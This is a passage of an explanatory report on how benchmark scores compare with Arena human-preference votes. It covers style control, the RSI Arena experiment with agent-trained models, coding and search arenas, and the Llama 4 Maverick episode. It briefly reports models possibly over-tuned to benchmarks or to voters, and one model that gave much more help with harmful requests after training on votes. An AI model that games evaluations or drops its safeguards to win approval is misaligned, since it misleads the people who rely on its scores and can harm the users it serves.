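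| Penalised | Fine logical distinctions and avoiding bias | Whether one sentence implies another, the bias test BBQ |

They attribute this to voters favouring fluent, brief and confident answers and underrating qualities that take careful checking, such as factual precision. It is plausible that people rarely verify a long derivation before they vote. But Maimon and colleagues infer these motives from correlations across 13 models, without measuring voters' reasons. The claim about brevity also conflicts with the experiment described below, in which voters chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

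The "penalised" group is especially doubtful. MMLU has a loading of 0.64 on that skill, not far below BBQ's 0.73, yet its ranking was close to Arena's in Spangher and colleagues' comparison. If voters really disliked whatever this skill measures, MMLU's ranking should agree poorly with Arena's too. The label therefore describes only some of the tasks behind the skill, and another way of summarising the same tasks could have led to a different conclusion. When Maimon and colleagues replaced factor analysis with principal component analysis, a closely related method, the correlation of the average with Arena fell from 0.73 to 0.28.

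The correlation of 0.97 is also partly luck, because HotpotQA was the best of 44 tasks. If every task had a true correlation of 0.80 with Arena and their errors were independent, the best of the 44 would be expected to reach about 0.95 with 13 models. Real tasks overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but HotpotQA's correlation would probably be lower in a new sample of models. The finding that votes correlate with broad competence is more reliable, since it rests on all 44 tasks.

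### Ten assistants built from one base model

Most comparisons with Arena include models of very different sizes and training. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed two of the biggest differences by starting every model from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Base, an NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant, and developers add that behaviour later, in post-training. Here, ten AI agents did the post-training, each working on its own copy of the base model. Each agent ran on a different frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3, and had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time. No human chose the data or wrote the training code.

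The ten resulting models have the same size and the same pretraining, so any differences come from the agents' work. Huang and colleagues tested them on 20 benchmarks and measured their progress toward NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant built from the same base:

progress = 100 × (model − base) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base)

On GPQA, for example, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA Instruct 66.0% and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0%, which is 61% of the way from the base model to NVIDIA Instruct. A model's overall progress is the median of these percentages over the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct was clearly ahead of the base model. It ranged from 32% for the Step-trained model to 76% for the Astra-trained one.

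Huang and colleagues collected votes by building a copy of Arena and opening it for four days to visitors at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, and to people online. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed the quality checks. The ratings use the 795 votes from battles in which the models could not search the web. With so few votes, a typical rating has a margin of error of about 50 points.

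Benchmark progress correlated with the ratings at ρ = 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Some of the agreement between tests and votes therefore remains when all the models have the same size and pretraining. The correlation varied widely between individual benchmarks, though. Huang and colleagues report seven of the correlations below, and the rest are calculated from their published scores. All are for ratings without style control. For the safety tests, a positive correlation means that voters preferred the safer models.

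| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Requests from real chats, judged by a language model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Hard requests from Arena users, judged by a language model | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| BBEH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 0.75 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite social bias | 0.75 |
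| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 0.57 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall, with a penalty for wrong answers | 0.30 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.26 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines | 0.24 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 0.22 |
| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics | 0.10 |
| MultiChallenge | Long conversations, judged by a language model | 0.08 |
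| StrongREJECT | Refusing to help with harmful requests | 0.08 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | −0.23 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | −0.24 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | −0.27 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Contest mathematics | −0.30 |
| MRCR | Finding repeated items in long texts | −0.49 |
| FORTRESS | Resisting prompts designed to extract dangerous help | −0.54 |

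With ten models, chance can produce correlations between about -0.65 and 0.65. Only the first six benchmarks fall outside this range, and we would expect one in 20 comparisons to do so by chance. The top and bottom of the table are informative, but the order in the middle is mostly due to chance.

BBQ is near the top here, meaning that models that did better on it tended to get higher ratings. This counts against the idea that voters penalise caution about bias. BBQ was also among the main tasks in the skill that Maimon and colleagues call penalised, so the two results point in different directions.

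GPQA also shows that a test can correlate with votes for reasons other than the knowledge it is meant to measure. It agreed with the votes far better than MMLU-Pro or SuperGPQA did, although all three are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. GPQA's marking program looks for a final line of the form "Answer: X". The Step-trained model left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, well below the base model. The Muse-trained model left it out of 1,335, often because it ran out of room while still reasoning, and scored 10.3%. Both models happened to be unpopular with voters, so their low scores raised GPQA's correlation. The Muse-trained model came first on MMLU-Pro. If it had also come first on GPQA, with the others in the same order, GPQA's ρ would have been 0.36 instead of 0.77.

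### First in mathematics, ninth with voters

The Muse-trained model is the experiment's clearest case of disagreement between benchmark scores and human votes. It solved 20 of the 30 AIME problems, while no other agent's model solved more than six. It also scored highest of the ten models on HMMT, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro and both long-document tests. Voters still ranked it ninth, or eighth with style control.

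Its agent, Muse Spark 1.3, had trained it on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, so the model learned to reason at length before answering. When it got an AIME problem right, its reasoning took a median of 6,475 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The voting site limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning. In 8.6% of its answers, the model reached the limit while still reasoning, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. The site also hid the reasoning, so voters saw a median of only 269 tokens, about half that of the Astra-trained model.

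Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks and votes measure different things, since long reasoning before a short final answer can raise a model's test score but lose it votes. This fits the evidence, but the conclusion is less general than it sounds, because the length limit meant that voters rarely saw the model solve a hard problem in the way that earned its AIME score. In addition, only 12% of voters' questions were about mathematics, and few people bring contest problems to a chat site.

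A single unusual model can change these correlations substantially. Removing the Muse-trained model raises ρ from 0.10 to 0.45 for AIME, from 0.22 to 0.53 for LiveCodeBench and from 0.26 to 0.60 for MMLU-Pro, while HMMT stays slightly negative, at −0.15. AIME was also too hard to rank the other nine models well, since three of them solved none of its problems. Across all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for AIME's correlation is about −0.57 to 0.69, so the experiment doesn't establish that mathematical ability and popularity are unrelated.

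### Why judged chat benchmarks come closest

WildBench and Arena-Hard have an advantage because their prompts resemble what voters ask. LMSYS selected Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from 200,000 questions typed into Arena. WildBench draws on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Voters in Huang and colleagues' experiment could write their own question or choose one from a bank that also came mostly from WildChat. Part of the 0.95 therefore reflects a shared source of questions, and WildBench might match the votes of people with different interests less closely.

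The judge also reads the whole answer, as a voter does. On GPQA, an answer without the line "Answer: C" loses the point even if the explanation is right, but a voter or a judge would hardly notice the omission. A judge can also give partial credit. On WildBench, the judge scores each of the 1,022 answers from 1 to 10, which separates weak models that all score at or near zero on AIME.

Judges and voters may also share preferences that have little to do with quality, especially for longer answers. In an LMSYS test, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in more detail raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so bias may not explain the whole increase.

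Voters in Huang and colleagues' experiment chose the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes. The share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Lists and bold text also helped an answer win. The median length of a model's answers correlated with its rating (ρ = 0.78), so length alone would have predicted the voters' ranking at least as well as the 12 benchmarks combined. Based on the published token counts, answer length correlates almost equally well with WildBench scores, at 0.79.

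A shared preference for long answers can't be the main reason WildBench agrees with human votes, though. Its correlation with the human-vote ratings falls only from 0.95 to 0.88 when style control adjusts those ratings for length and formatting. The adjustment may be incomplete, but WildBench scores seem to reflect much of what voters like besides length and formatting.

Using a language model as the judge is also not enough to make a benchmark track human votes. On MultiChallenge, a judge checks whether the model's last reply in a long conversation meets a specific requirement, such as remembering something the user said earlier. MultiChallenge scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the votes. The ten models all passed between 13% and 17% of the 266 conversations, and each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so their order was mostly noise. SciCode, which runs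 the models' code against tests instead of using a judge, had a correlation of 0.82.

### What happened when agents trained on the votes

Developers routinely use people's preferences to improve the next version of a model. In the second stage of their experiment, Huang and colleagues let the agents do the same. Each agent received the 213 to 276 accepted battles involving its own model, with both answers and the vote for each. It then had three more days and about 500 GPU-hours to improve the model. The new models competed on a separate voting site, with NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference.

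Eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Benchmark progress changed by a median of only 2 percentage points. Models that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks, and the correlation between the two changes was −0.19.

Two models show how this can happen:

- The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points with voters and 4 on benchmarks. In the first stage its median answer had been 61 tokens long and it had the lowest rating. Its new answers had a median of 508 tokens.
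- The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on benchmarks. Much of the loss came from format, since 1,435 of its 1,584 GPQA answers now lacked the required last line. It also gave much more help with harmful requests than before.

Longer answers were an obvious way to win votes, but one agent's conclusion that length was "the only lever" did not hold for every model. The Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers of the same length as before, and the Astra-trained model cut its median answer from 519 to 305 tokens and stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct.

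The median gain is less certain than "eight of ten" sounds, because all ten gains are measured against the same reference, NVIDIA Instruct. That model joined on the third day of the first stage, and the confidence interval for its rating in that stage ran from 990 to 1,200. If the rating was 28 points too high, the median gain disappears. The votes also can't explain all the gains, because the agents had extra time and computing power, and MiniMax's agent did not train on its battles.

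An error in the reference would shift all ten models equally, so it wouldn't affect the correlation of −0.19. The correlation is still uncertain, because eight of the ten models' benchmark scores changed by 4 points or less, which leaves little variation to measure, and ten models is a small sample. The confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.50, so the experiment rules out a very close link between the two kinds of improvement, but not a moderate one.

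The correlation between overall benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings also fell, from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30 in the second. Some decline was to be expected because the standard deviation of the ratings dropped from 60 points to 38. The formula for restricted range predicts a correlation of about 0.55, and ten models are too few to distinguish that from 0.30. WildBench still had a correlation of 0.79.

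### Coding, mathematics and search

Arena publishes separate ratings for coding questions, which should be easier to compare with coding tests than a general ranking. Two projects have also collected votes on code in settings closer to programmers' work. In *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developers installed a code editor extension that offered two completions from different models, and accepting one counted as a vote. The study gathered 11,604 votes on ten models. *BigCodeArena* (2025) ran the generated programs so that voters could see the result as well as the code.

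| Where people voted | ρ with Arena's coding ratings | ρ with static coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | 0.62 | LiveBench 0.10, BigCodeBench −0.10, LiveCodeBench −0.15 |
| BigCodeArena | 0.68 | BigCodeBench 0.43 |

In both projects, votes on code agreed better with Arena's votes than with the tests. The Copilot Arena comparisons cover only eight to ten models, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.62 from zero or even from −0.15, but the agreement between the two projects is encouraging.

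Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the realistic mix of tasks in their data, which covers 103 programming languages and many unfinished files. The task was also unusual because most completions had to fit between existing lines of code, and chat models often repeated code that was already there. Better prompts reduced this problem, but the votes probably still reflect both this skill and general programming ability. Developers also took a median of seven seconds to choose, which is long enough to see whether a suggestion looks right but not to test it.

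Only 40% of Arena's coding questions contain any code, according to Chi and colleagues, while benchmarks such as SWE-bench always start from an existing project. This may be why *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which tests models on real requests to edit code, found a correlation of only 0.11 with Arena across 30 models and 0.32 with SWE-bench across 17. The paper gives a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.11, but a correlation at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time in a sample of 30, so these figures should be treated with caution.

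One reason coding tests miss what voters want may be that they check only whether the program works. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A recursive function returns the right numbers and passes the tests, but it doesn't use the loop the user asked for. To measure whether models follow such instructions, the researchers took over 2,000 problems from LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench and added five instructions to each, such as a maximum line length or a style of documentation. Programs then checked both the code's results and whether it followed each instruction.

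Across 31 models, a score that combined correctness with following instructions matched Arena's coding ratings better than either part alone. On realistic programming tasks, advanced models differed mainly in how well they followed instructions. Both results make sense if most leading models can already write a working program for an ordinary request. But the instructions came from style guides rather than from Arena's users, so the better match could also mean that careful models do well both at following such instructions and in Arena's ratings.

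The evidence on mathematics benchmarks comes from comparing them with votes on all kinds of questions, not just mathematical ones. Maimon and colleagues found that GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, correlated strongly with Arena ratings, while Huang and colleagues found that the contest problems of AIME and HMMT did not. Difficulty may explain the difference. School-level problems are close to what people ask and separate weak models from average ones, whereas contest problems mostly separate models that have learned to reason at length from those that haven't.

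Benchmarks differ most in how well they track votes when the models being ranked search the web. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six benchmarks for such models with the ratings on Arena's Search board. BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, had a ρ of 0.76, while Deep Research Bench had −0.90, almost the reverse of the voters' order. But each comparison covers only four to six models. Five of the six models were also within 17 points of each other on the Search board, and a 17-point lead means the higher-rated model is expected to win only 52% of the votes, so a benchmark can rank those five in nearly any order without departing much from the votes.

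## Which models do the two rankings place far apart?

OpenAI's reasoning models show the clearest mismatch in late 2026, scoring near the top on benchmarks but ranking much lower with Arena's voters. Several small reasoning models and Microsoft's Phi-4 show the same pattern. Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 win more votes than their benchmark scores suggest. Most of these differences are smaller than they look, because a model can drop many places on Arena by losing a few percent of its votes.

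### Fourteen models on both lists

The table below compares 14 models from August 2025 to August 2026. The benchmark scores are from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as of September 1, 2026, and the ratings are from Arena's text board of about November 18. Brackets show the reasoning effort of the version on Arena, where Arena gives one. Ranks are among these 14 models only, and a plus sign in the rank gap means the model ranks lower on Arena than on the ECI.

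| Model | ECI (90% interval) | ECI place | Arena rating (95% interval) | Arena place | Rank gap | Larger than the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 1 | 1,504 ± 4 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 2 | 1,487 ± 4 | 5 | +3 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 3 | 1,501 ± 4 | 3 | 0 | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 4 | 1,493 ± 6 | 4 | 0 | no |
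| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 5 | 1,503 ± 3 | 2 | −3 | no |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 6 | 1,437 ± 4 | 13 | +7 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 7 | 1,486 ± 4 | 6 | −1 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 (150.5–153.4) | 8 | 1,473 ± 4 | 8 | 0 | no |
| GPT-5 (High) | 150.0 (fixed) | 9 | 1,435 ± 5 | 14 | +5 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (High) | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 10 | 1,474 ± 4 | 7 | −3 | no |
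| GPT-5.1 (High) | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | 11 | 1,455 ± 4 | 11 | 0 | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 12 | 1,458 ± 4 | 9 | −3 | no |
| GLM-5 | 146.2 (144.5–147.9) | 13 | 1,457 ± 4 | 10 | −3 | no |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | 14 | 1,452 ± 7 | 12 | −2 | yes |

The last column is based on the range of possible places that each interval gives, as in Arena's rank spread. A gap is larger than the uncertainty only if the model's ranges on the two lists don't overlap. GPT-5.2's ranges don't overlap, since it could be from 2nd to 9th on the index but only 13th or 14th on Arena. Gemma 4 31B's gap is only two places but also exceeds the uncertainty, because the index puts it clearly last and Arena puts it between 9th and 12th. GLM-5 has a larger gap than Gemma 4 31B, but it doesn't exceed the uncertainty because both of its ranges include 12th.

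Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is 0.73 across the 14 models and 0.91 without GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. Dropping the worst outliers always raises a correlation, but these two models account for much of the disagreement. Even for them, the gap between the rankings corresponds to a modest difference in votes. Gemini 3 Pro has almost the same ECI as GPT-5.2 and would get about 57% of the votes against it.

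The two lists may also include different versions of a model. Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.1 with a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens, while the reasoning version on Arena has 16,000. The size of this effect varies. On Arena, GPT-5.1 at high effort scores 17 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.2 gained 17 points from a better setting, it would rise only from 13th to 12th in the table.

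A second index also places GPT-5.2 above models that beat it on Arena. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave GPT-5.2 50 points at its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. Arena's voters ranked the same three models in the opposite order, with 49 rating points between first and last. The gap therefore isn't a product of Epoch's statistical method, though the two indexes use similar kinds of tests and could share a bias.

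Three explanations remain possible for why GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 rank higher on benchmarks than in human votes. OpenAI may have tuned them to the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Voters may dislike how they write or find their answers less useful for everyday questions. Or the benchmarks may correctly measure abilities that a short chat doesn't test, such as completing long coding tasks. Gemma 4 31B ranks higher in human votes than on benchmarks, possibly because its answers are unusually pleasant to read or because it is better at ordinary requests than at the difficult tests that now dominate the index.

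### The newest models

Epoch's data stop just before the autumn releases. On Arena's board of November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520 points, Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507, Claude Fable 5.1 ninth with 1,502 and Muse Spark 1.3 twelfth with 1,498. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 joined the text board in September, both at high reasoning settings, but neither was in the top 15. Around November 18, the highest OpenAI model was 23rd, with 1,485 ± 4, and the highest SpaceXAI model was 40th, with 1,475 ± 5, so GPT-6 Astra can't have been above 23rd then, nor Grok 4.7 above 40th.

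The same limit applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which does have an ECI score. Its score of 161.1 is well above Claude Opus 4.6's 155.0, and their intervals don't overlap. On Arena the order is reversed, again without overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has at most 1,485. An 18-point gap would give Claude Opus 4.6 only 53% of the votes.

This kind of reversal also occurs within one company. Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranks lower in Arena votes than on benchmarks. Anthropic released it in July 2026, five months after Claude Opus 4.6. It has an ECI of 161.6, but in November it was outside Arena's top 15 and at least 10 points behind Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have changed the model's style, focused its training on work that chat users rarely ask for, or tuned it to the tests.

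Part of the change may come from the indexes themselves. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced its index with version 5. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Long office projects, workflow automation, code changes and command-line tasks make up 60% of the total. Arena introduces its text board by asking which model is best at "everyday chat". As an index moves toward long tasks with tools, its ranking can diverge from the voters' even if neither the models nor the voters change.

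The index depends partly on preference, though. Its largest knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, counts for 15% of the index, and part of the test's score comes from language models that compare two pieces of work and choose the one with the better analysis or presentation.

Smaller revisions can also affect rank gaps. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its answer checking to a newer grading model. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Only 5.8 points separated the top six models in Wu and colleagues' October sample, so a gain of that size could move a model several places. Some published totals are also estimates. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language models with their index scores, records an estimate when Artificial Analysis has not finished its evaluation.

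Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Arena, ranked 14th on one Artificial Analysis leaderboard in November 2026, with 1,733 ± 24 points. That leaderboard lists some models more than once at different settings, and the eighth entry was only 37 points ahead, so the ranking is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

### Similar scores, different votes

Larger differences appear further down the lists. Each row below pairs two models with similar ECI scores but different Arena ratings, and the last column gives the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model. The pairs were chosen as striking examples, so they don't show how common such differences are.

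| Less popular model | ECI | Arena | More popular model | ECI | Arena | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (High) | 141.1 | 1,338 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 1,445 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.7 | 1,352 | Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | 1,452 | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 131.0 | 1,271 or less | Gemma 3 27B | 130.8 | 1,365 | at least 63% |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 1,391 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | 1,445 | 58% |
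| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 1,327 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 1,358 | 54% |

Three of the less popular models are small reasoning models from OpenAI. GPT-4.5, by contrast, is a very large model that answers without reasoning first. One possible explanation is that reasoning greatly improves a small model's results in mathematics and coding but can't supply facts it never learned. A voter who asks about a film or a medical symptom may then get a better answer from GPT-4.5. If so, the votes reflect a useful quality that the index underweights.

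But the same gap could also arise if the small models write tersely or drily, or if their training concentrated on test-like problems. The same question arose with the Muse-trained model in *RSI Arena*, which ranked first on AIME and ninth with voters.

Phi-4 has long had a reputation for doing better on tests than in use, and its rankings fit that reputation. It is level with Gemma 3 27B on the index but ranks 331st on Arena, where Gemma ranks 211th. Over-tuning is an obvious possible explanation. Language is another, because Arena's overall board includes questions in many languages, while the index relies mostly on English tests. If Phi-4 is as weak outside English as Phi-3-medium was in Thellmann and colleagues' tests, voters are penalising a real limitation that the index hardly measures.

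The ECI is less precise for older and smaller models. Phi-4's 90% interval runs from 125.3 to 132.4, so its true level may be several points below Gemma 3 27B's. That could explain some of the gap in votes, but probably not 94 points or more.

### Chat and reasoning versions of one model

Comparing two versions of the same model removes many of the differences between companies. In July 2025, Alibaba released an Instruct version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. The Thinking version is clearly ahead on the ECI, at 144.8 against 139.0, but clearly behind on Arena, with 1,400 ± 7 points against 1,422 ± 3. Voters would choose the Instruct version over the Thinking version about 53% of the time.

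Arena lists eight Claude models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7, both with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version is rated higher in every pair, by 1 to 15 points. Voters therefore don't dislike reasoning models in general. Alibaba trained its two versions separately, whereas each of Anthropic's pairs is one model with a setting turned on or off. Separate training can change the style and content of the answers, so it may matter more to voters than the reasoning itself.

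The benchmark gap between a company's chat and reasoning models can be large. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick replies that came out two weeks later, has 143.6. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Instant is roughly a year behind GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

Voters don't always see such a gap, and sometimes they prefer the chat version. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), which lists Arena's leading models from April 8, 2026, puts the chat version of GPT-5.2 eighth, while the high-effort version isn't in the top 18. GPT-5.4 followed the usual order, with the high-effort version sixth and the ordinary version sixteenth.

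Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a preference ranking of its own called Showdown. Its votes come from users of Scale's own chat platform, so it offers a partly independent check on Arena. In March 2026, Showdown ranked 26 entries, with shared places for some of them:

| Family | Chat version | Reasoning version, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1st (8,508 votes) | 11th (8,392 votes) |
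| GPT-5 | 8th (11,529 votes) | 24th (16,606 votes) |

Scale's voters preferred the chat version in both families. They also ranked GPT-5 at medium effort near the bottom, although the ECI ranks GPT-5 among the strongest models on Showdown's list. The low ratings these models get on Arena are therefore not peculiar to Arena's voters.

Three entries on Showdown have an asterisk: GPT-5 at medium effort, o3 and o4-mini. All are OpenAI reasoning models in the last five rows of the ranking. The asterisk probably concerns formatting. When other companies use these models through OpenAI's programming interface, they often return plain text without headings, bold or neat lists. On a site that shows the answers unchanged, they would look worse than in ChatGPT. If that is the reason, GPT-5's 24th place partly reflects how Scale ran the model. It wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2, which has no asterisk, came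 ten places below its chat version.

Arena's voters disagree with Scale's about GPT-5. An earlier Arena board had the high-effort version at 1,442 points and GPT-5 Chat at 1,430. In November 2026 the figures were 1,435 ± 5 and 1,427 ± 4, so the reasoning version was still slightly ahead, although the intervals now overlap. Several differences between the sites could explain this:

- Arena tested GPT-5 at high effort and Scale at medium effort.
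- Plain text may have counted against GPT-5 on Showdown, while Arena's style control adjusts for formatting.
- The two groups of voters may ask different questions or have different tastes.

The Claude pairs also change order between the sites, though only slightly. On Showdown, the reasoning version ranks one or two places lower in four of the five pairs, all except Claude Opus 4.5. There is therefore no single human-preference ranking to compare a benchmark against, and a small rank gap on Arena could disappear or reverse with another site's voters.

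Style is the most natural explanation to test for the chat versions, because developers train them specifically for conversation. But voters also use them for conversation, and a direct, readable answer that arrives quickly may be more useful for an ordinary question. A mathematics test would give no credit for those qualities. Reasoning models may also be over-tuned to benchmarks, since they learn largely from problems with checkable answers, which resemble those in benchmarks.

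### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known mismatch involved two versions of a model with nearly the same name. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, with downloadable weights. In its announcement, Meta quoted an Arena rating of 1,417, which put Maverick second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. That rating belonged to what Meta called an experimental chat version, which a note described as optimised for conversation, and not to the model people could download.

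Users soon noticed that the experimental version gave long, chatty answers with many emojis, while the released one gave much briefer and plainer answers. On April 7, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the questions, answers and votes. It said that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference.

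Arena said it would add the released version to the board and revise its leaderboard policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained the Llama 4 models on test sets. When the released version was rated a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted on Willison's blog (2025) that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to the top of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. He concluded that Meta would "index primarily on the products" instead.

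Meta reported benchmark scores for Maverick, including 80.5% on MMLU-Pro and 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, but it didn't publish separate scores for the experimental version, so nobody outside Meta can say whether the tuning that won votes also changed its test scores. The case shows that a developer can move a model about 30 places without releasing a more capable one, but it doesn't show that the two versions were equally good.

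The released version has done poorly with voters ever since. By November 22, 2026, it was 260th of 427 on Arena, and on Scale's Showdown it shared last place with o4-mini. It fell from 32nd to 260th mostly because newer models joined the ranking, but it also does badly compared with models that have similar benchmark scores. Its ECI of 133.0 is about the same as DeepSeek-V3's, but its rating is 31 points lower. It is also rated slightly below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which has an ECI of 129.0.

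Meta tuned the experimental version for what voters like, so its style and tuning are a single explanation for its success with voters. Some of its longer answers may also have been more helpful, but we can't tell from the published votes whether voters preferred them for their helpfulness or their charm. The released version won fewer votes than its benchmark scores would suggest. Possible explanations include its plain style, over-tuning to benchmarks, and weaknesses that the benchmarks don't cover.

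### Two cases from 2024

Complaints about surprising ranks on Arena began well before Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in July 2024, and it soon rose close to the top. Many users found this hard to believe, and were just as surprised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a favourite among programmers, didn't rank higher. LMSYS raised both cases in August 2024 when it introduced style control.

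Controlling for style raised Claude's ranking and lowered GPT-4o mini's, which fits the idea that GPT-4o mini had gained votes from the look and length of its answers. On the subset of hard prompts with style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest version of ChatGPT-4o. The difficulty of the prompts also matters. A small model can answer easy questions almost as well as a large one, so a ranking based mostly on easy questions will place them close together even if voters judge every answer carefully.

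The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet now ranks above GPT-4o mini on Arena, as critics expected. On the November 2026 board, Claude has 1,343 ± 3 points and GPT-4o mini has 1,318 ± 4, so Claude would win about 54% of votes between them. The ECI also places Claude higher, at 130.0 to 126.9. Style control probably contributed to the change on Arena, but the board also has millions of newer votes and harder questions than in 2024. Over-tuning to benchmarks is a poor explanation for the earlier disagreement, because the votes later moved toward the benchmark order.

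## Does the style of answers explain the disagreement?

Style explains a good deal about how people vote, but little of the disagreement between votes and benchmarks. Longer answers with more formatting win more often, and adjusting for this can move a model dozens of places in the rankings. But where researchers have compared both the adjusted and raw rankings with benchmarks, the adjusted ones agree no better. These results mostly cover features that software can count, such as length and bold text. The effect of a charming tone or a mistake stated confidently is much harder to measure.

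### How style control works

Style control, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets it out, starts by counting the four features in each answer: tokens, markdown headers, list items and bold phrases. For each one, it then compares the two answers in a battle:

difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each difference so that 1 equals one standard deviation across all battles.

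The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula alongside the two models:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each β is a model's strength before conversion to Arena's scale, and each γ is the weight of one style feature. The fit estimates all of them together from the votes. In 2024 the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Since e^0.249 is 1.28, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning. If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would get 56% of the votes.

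Suppose model A answers a question with 600 tokens, six list items, three headers and nine bold phrases, while model B uses 300 tokens, two list items, one header and three bold phrases. The difference divided by the two answers' total is 0.33 for length and 0.5 for each of the other features. For simplicity, assume each of these values equals one standard deviation. Style then adds 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold, a total of 0.323 in A's favour.

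Suppose A always writes like this and wins 64% of its votes against B. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.575. In the ordinary formula, all 0.575 counts toward A's own rating, which puts A 100 points ahead. With style control, 0.323 of it counts as the effect of style, which leaves 0.252, or a lead of 44 points. The adjusted ratings predict that A would win 56% of the votes if both answers had the same length and formatting.

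The weights come largely from differences between answers by the same model. If models win more often on the questions where they write more than usual, the fit gives length a positive weight. It then applies that weight to every model, including those that always write long answers.

### Rank changes on Arena

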